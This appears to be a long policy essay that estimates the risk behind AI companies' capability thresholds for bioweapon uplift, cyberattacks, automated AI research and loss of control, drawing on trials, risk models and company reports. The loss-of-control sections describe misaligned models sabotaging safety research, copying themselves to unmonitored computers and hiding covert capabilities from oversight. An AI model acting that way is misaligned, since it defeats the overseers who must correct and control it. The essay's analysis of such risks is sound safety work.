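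Automation could make that difference matter less. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. An attacker would need access to such a robot, but would need less manual skill.

A trial of beginners could also miss any help that AI gives people with slightly more training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university-level training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's threshold refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", which could include both groups.

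The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expect slow progress. After they learned the trial's results, their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their record gives little reason to trust these forecasts, since their median forecast for the original trial was 27% and the actual rate was 5%.

### What company tests can show

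Companies rarely have time for an eight-week trial before a release, so they rely mainly on quicker tests. Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies' biological tests for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had run any biological tests.

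A high score on these question sets doesn't clearly show that a model can help with real laboratory work, which is much messier than a written test. By June 2025, models had outscored the experts on most of the public sets, so the tests could no longer provide much reassurance.

Ho and Berg also found that companies described many of their other tests too vaguely for outsiders to interpret. In one Anthropic trial on planning an attack, the threshold for "significant additional risk" was a fivefold improvement, and people using only the internet scored 25%. If the maximum score was 100%, the largest possible improvement was fourfold, so no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

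*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends ratios of this kind because they allow comparisons between tasks. But a ratio alone gives little information about risk. In Righetti's model, a fivefold improvement from 1% to 5% of graduates adds about 0.12 percentage points to the yearly risk, while one from 5% to 25% adds about 0.6 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues are more persuasive about statistics. They criticise earlier studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples and missing comparison groups. They want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be dangerous. They also argue that a developer that claims its model is safe should show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance.

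Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that one outlier affected it, but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial is too small to support this conclusion, and because it compares two AI models, it can't show how much either one helps novices beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

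### Physical obstacles

Sceptics argue that written tests miss the hardest parts of making a weapon. Ho and Berg discuss two of the sceptics' objections: that laboratory work requires physical skills people learn only by practice, and that attackers need equipment and premises that are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed.

These objections affect the estimates differently. If physical skill is hard to teach, AI will take longer to reach Righetti's threshold, but the risk at the threshold stays the same, because he defines it by what graduates can do in a laboratory. If equipment is the obstacle, the risk at the threshold is lower, because participants in his hypothetical trial, like those in the real one, would be given a laboratory. He allows for this in his model by assuming that only about a quarter of capable graduates could overcome the practical obstacles.

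SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) takes the opposite view about skill. It argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The Active Site trial gives both sides some support. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on practice. But only about one in seventeen of all participants completed the three core tasks.

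Ho and Berg conclude that company tests do not provide strong evidence that AI can help amateurs make biological weapons, but that nobody can rule it out. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

### What a wide range can still rule out

Although the estimates are very uncertain, even the lowest exceeds some risk tolerances. Suppose a company accepts at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing an epidemic, in line with the loosest industrial limit for large accidents. With all five inputs in the table at the low ends of their ranges, AI at Righetti's threshold still adds about 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the company's limit.

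To stay within its stated tolerance, the company would need safeguards that removed about 99% of the risk, and it would have to apply them to models just below the threshold as well. If the tolerance were instead 0.5 points a year, the estimates could not show whether the company was meeting it.

The low figure is also enough to justify some safeguards. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, 0.01 percentage points of annual risk equals about 240 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that removed 90% of that risk would be worth about $1.9 billion a year at the value the US government assigns to a life.

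People who reject Righetti's ranges can avoid these conclusions. Anyone confident that no known virus design could cause an epidemic would put the risk far below 0.01 points. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, at 0.005% or less. But a company that relies on such a low estimate should be able to explain which of Righetti's inputs it thinks is wrong.

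### What would narrow the range

A trial can test a threshold only if its wording specifies who receives help, with what task, for how long and how much they must improve. Righetti's wording does this, but "significantly help" does not. A trial would need about 145 people in each group, roughly twice as many as Active Site had, to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in success from 1% to 11%. For a rise from 1% to 2%, it would need about 3,800 in each group. A company that wants its threshold to cover gains this small will have to rely on indirect tests.

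Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. It considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, and notes that adding another AI model to an existing trial is cheap.

The largest source of uncertainty is how many people would attack. Better trials would do little to reduce it, but data on attempts could help much more. Righetti's central figures imply that, even before AI reaches his threshold, two or three people a year worldwide put at least a month's work into such an attack. If his rates are wrong by a factor of ten, the true number is either about 26 a year or about one every four years. Over a decade, that is roughly 260 attempts or three, and even patchy records could distinguish between the two.

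AI companies also see some relevant behaviour by their users. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that raised concerns. Such cases do not show how many attacks were attempted, and these five involved scientists rather than novices. The disclosures would be more useful if companies defined cases in the same way and reported how many users they had checked.

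Companies could also publish the calculations they already make. Anthropic wrote in its Claude 4 model card, which Ho and Berg quote, that its best estimates of real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model". If Anthropic published that model and its inputs, outsiders could enter their own estimate of how many people would attack and see whether the threshold still looked acceptable. Some of the biology would have to stay private, but Righetti published his probabilities while withholding sensitive details about which viruses might spread.

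## What can be recovered for cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control

Righetti could estimate the danger at a biological threshold because he could count the people who might attack and list what each would have to do. Analysts can estimate the danger from cyberattacks in much the same way, and they have better records to work from. Automated AI research is harder to assess because its threshold is a speed, and loss of control is harder because the attacker would be the AI model itself.

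### A method for cyberattacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that SaferAI developed by modelling AI-assisted cyberattacks. The method multiplies four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack.

An analyst picks a scenario, defined by the attacker, the target and the type of attack, and estimates the inputs for attackers who use little or no AI. The analyst then chooses a measure of AI ability, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. Experts estimate how much each input would change if a model reached a given score. They give a most likely value and a range, and a simulation combines the ranges, as in Righetti's model. Few people know both AI and the relevant field, so Murray and colleagues also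 tried using language models to make the estimates, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts.

Here is an invented example, for criminals who lock companies' files and demand a ransom.

| Input | Little or no AI | With a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 50% |
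| Chance of then taking control of it | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that the victim can't recover without paying | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $400 million |

A test of the model's hacking skill might detect the improvement in taking control of a network, which alone would double the damage, but not that criminals had also started to attack twice as often.

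Cyber estimates have a large advantage over biological ones because events can prove them wrong fairly quickly. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses barely move, its makers know to review it. Nobody could check in this way a forecast of one epidemic every 640 years. Cyberattacks also leave records of how attackers work. Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than 12,000 incidents involving AI to find the steps that cost attackers the most, then measured how much AI reduced those costs.

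But there is still little data on how much damage AI has caused, so a rise in losses could have another cause. The records are also least useful for the attacks that companies' thresholds are meant to prevent. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and even a long list of ransom payments is little help in estimating how often harm that large would occur.

The invented example adds $300 million a year in expected damage. That could come entirely from small attacks, with no chance of severe harm, or from a 0.15% yearly chance of a single attack that does $200 billion in damage. To distinguish these cases, an analyst has to estimate how likely losses of each size are. SaferAI's method can do this, since it can give the probability that a year's damage exceeds a given amount. Subtracting that probability without the AI model from the probability with it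 would give something close to *r(c)*.

### Matching the method to a company's threshold

OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber capability covers a model that removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Its "Critical" threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

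These descriptions give an analyst some idea of which inputs would change. At "High", the number of attempts would probably change most. At "Critical", attackers would start to succeed against targets that are almost out of reach today, and the damage per success could rise sharply. However, neither description corresponds to a particular test score, so someone would have to choose one or ask experts to work directly from the description. That seems feasible for "High" but is much less so for "Critical", because most past attackers were far less capable and a set of hacking tasks can't distinguish between models that solve nearly all of them.

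The value of *r(c)* would also depend on the defenders. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. If a release helps companies fix flaws faster than criminals can exploit them, *r(c)* could be negative.

SaferAI's method can therefore quantify cyber risk, but an analyst can't yet use it to infer OpenAI's risk tolerance without supplying the link between the score and the threshold. Even less can be inferred for Anthropic, because its August 2026 Risk Report rates the risk from misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not from customers who use its models for cyberattacks.

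### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the conditions for the second route. Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough by itself, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast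 may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to the filing for its share sale, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of progress and on the abilities it expected future models to have, not on the performance of its current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

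In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of that report. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

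The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to matter for safety, and probably too small to measure. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true factor was above 2.

Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. This is the closest thing to an outside estimate of *r(T)* for automated research, and it suggests that a company can be at or very near this threshold without posing much immediate danger. METR calls it an "early warning threshold", so risk should ideally be low when a company crosses it. However, METR's judgement is qualitative and applies to particular models with the safeguards they had in July.

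### Why nobody has turned the pace of research into a probability

A faster pace is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous capability would normally arrive in 18 months, and its safeguards take 12 months to build. At double the pace, the capability arrives in nine months, and the company has a dangerous model without adequate safeguards for three months. If the safeguards take only six months, the same doubling leaves no gap. The same threshold can therefore carry different levels of risk, and estimating the risk would require forecasting which capabilities will arrive, when they will arrive, and how long each safeguard will take to build.

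The harms that Anthropic has in mind include large shifts of power within or between countries, and humans losing control of AI. Unlike epidemics, these have no comparable past events to count, and there is no agreed list of steps from faster research to either outcome. Some of the harm would come from faster research leading sooner to models that can help with weapons, so adding a figure for automated research to the biological and cyber figures would count part of the risk twice.

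Outsiders also lack some of the evidence. According to Zinner, METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from communicating forecasts for future models, among other material. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers would most need the forecasts, because Anthropic based its determination largely on expectations.

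Missing the crossing is a particular problem for this threshold. In the first version of its filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. *m*, in the notation used for biology, is therefore unlikely to be small. By the time a series of finished models shows faster progress, the research behind them is over. Acting on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November, reduces this delay but makes the decision harder for others to check.

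### What Anthropic did next

After the determination, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". For this stage, its policy includes plans to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The policy also includes plans to test its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings. Anthropic doesn't state how far these measures should reduce the risk.

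On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with development.

The pause should reduce the risk of misuse, since the public can't use an unreleased model. It does less to reduce the risk from automated research, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. There was a precedent in August, when Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one, but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely to come from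 customers' use than from its own. By that assessment, a pause on releases alone leaves the larger source of this risk in place.

### Loss of control, claim by claim

Anthropic's most detailed public argument about loss of control is in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The argument concerns misalignment, where a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. For instance, a misaligned model inside an AI company might sabotage safety research or copy itself to unmonitored computers. The argument rests on eight claims.

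| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| Models have strong "covert capabilities", meaning they can undermine oversight | "Unlikely" |
| Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | "Low" |
| Undiscovered severe misalignment across a model's behaviour | "Very unlikely" |
| Expected harm from undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | "Low" |
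| Preventing catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | "Likely" |
| Preventing catastrophe from undiscovered misalignment across a model's behaviour | "Somewhat likely" |
| The list of ways in which things could go wrong | "Sufficient" |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | "Low" |

None of these headline claims includes a number, but the reasoning behind them has much the same form as SaferAI's. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic combines judgments of how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would cause if nobody intervened, and how likely safeguards are to fail. For known misalignment, the likelihood that it exists is high because Anthropic has seen examples, so the argument depends on the other two judgments. If Anthropic gave numbers for all three, a reader could calculate a probability of catastrophe.

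The claims also depend on one another. Anthropic takes the absence of severe misalignment in earlier models as evidence that the new ones don't have it either, but that evidence is good only if the earlier models could not have hidden it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that models lack strong covert capabilities, and that the chance of undiscovered severe misalignment is 0.1% if they lack them and 10% if they have them. The overall chance is then about 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where models have these capabilities, which Anthropic considers unlikely.

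### What "very unlikely" can mean

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, described the trouble with such words in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, his office called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Some organisations have since assigned numbers to words for probability, but the numbers differ. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of at most 10%, while US intelligence agencies use it for 5–20%. The panel uses "unlikely" for anything up to 33%, and the agencies use it for 20–45%.

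On the US scale, "likely" means 55% to 80%. If Anthropic's "somewhat likely" means the same, its safeguards would fail to prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered pervasive misalignment 20% to 45% of the time. Multiplying this by the scale's range for "very unlikely" gives 1% to 9%, before allowing for the chance that such a model would never attempt anything catastrophic. But a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.1%, and thinks the safeguards would fail 20% of the time, gets 0.02%, which is lower by a factor of up to 450.

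Anthropic presumably means a probability well below 9%, since it calls the overall risk low. But "low" has no agreed range either, and it describes expected harm, which depends on severity as well as probability. A 0.01% chance of human extinction is a low probability, but it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

A developer can also use the same words after the risk has increased. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and in its report on a later model, Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its rating for misalignment to "low", and Axios reports that recent cybersecurity incidents were the reason. Anthropic added that the evidence could plausibly still support "very low". These reports show that Anthropic thinks the risk is rising, but nobody outside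 the company can tell whether it rose by half or tenfold.

Anthropic also changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", after finding that its filters had been off in one part of its systems for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in the search for misuse that followed, an AI model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk.

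This was the right response, because the original rating had assumed that the filters were working, and the lack of harm was partly luck. By Anthropic's account, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the contractors before April 2026. The episode shows that estimates of *k*, the share of risk that safeguards leave, should include the chance that a safeguard is switched off.

Outside review helps less than it could. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their METR review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers in that position can judge whether the argument is coherent, but it is much harder for them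 to check whether "unlikely" means 20% or 2%.

Other companies give outsiders less to examine. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, including Google DeepMind's. They found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that companies typically described open research problems rather than safeguards. Estimating how much risk a safeguard leaves makes little sense before anyone has built it.

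### OpenAI's safety cases

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI addresses loss of control during training. It now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI expects that to be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

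The documentation should cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it, and monitors what it does. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a colleague from outside the team then writes an objection report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and separately assessing the risk. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

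The veto in effect sets the company's risk tolerance at that of its most cautious leader. Suppose three leaders agree that a run carries a 0.3% chance of serious harm, and would personally accept 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. The third leader stops the run, so the company's tolerance is in effect 0.1%. If that person leaves and a successor would accept 1%, the tolerance rises to 0.5% without any change in the rules. Asking each leader to record an estimate and a limit would make the tolerance visible, at least inside the company. The separate assessment in the objection report would be a natural place to start.

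### Could the tolerances be equal?

A company that wanted to accept the same amount of risk in every area would first have to decide how to compare risks across areas. An unprotected model just below Righetti's biological threshold would add about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, or about 22,500 expected deaths a year. At the US government's value per life, those deaths would amount to a loss of about $197 billion a year.

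If the company wanted equal expected losses, its cyber threshold could allow $197 billion a year in extra damage. If it wanted an equal chance of severe harm, the threshold could allow a 0.9-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack. That increase adds an expected loss of $1.8 billion a year, about a hundredth of the first figure.

No company has explained how it would make this choice, and little suggests that any has set its thresholds to match. Equal ratings are not evidence that one has. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risks from misalignment, automated research and known chemical and biological weapons all as "low". If "low" covers yearly probabilities from 0.01% to 1%, one of these risks could be a hundred times as likely as another. According to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), automated research kept its "low" rating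 even though Anthropic sounded less sure of it, because models had become too capable for its best tests.

An analyst can still compare a company's ratings in one area over time. If someone linked a cyber threshold to a test score, an analyst could also compare the risks from biology and cyberattacks in dollars. Comparing either with automated AI research would require a forecast of the effects of faster AI progress.

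Loss of control is the hardest to compare, because its worst outcome would kill far more people. Suppose safeguards cut the biological risk to 0.09 points, or about 2,250 expected deaths a year, and the company wants no more expected deaths than that from a loss of control that would kill everyone. The yearly probability of losing control would then have to be below about one in 3.6 million. The climate panel's scale is too coarse to specify a probability that low, because its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers anything up to one in a hundred.
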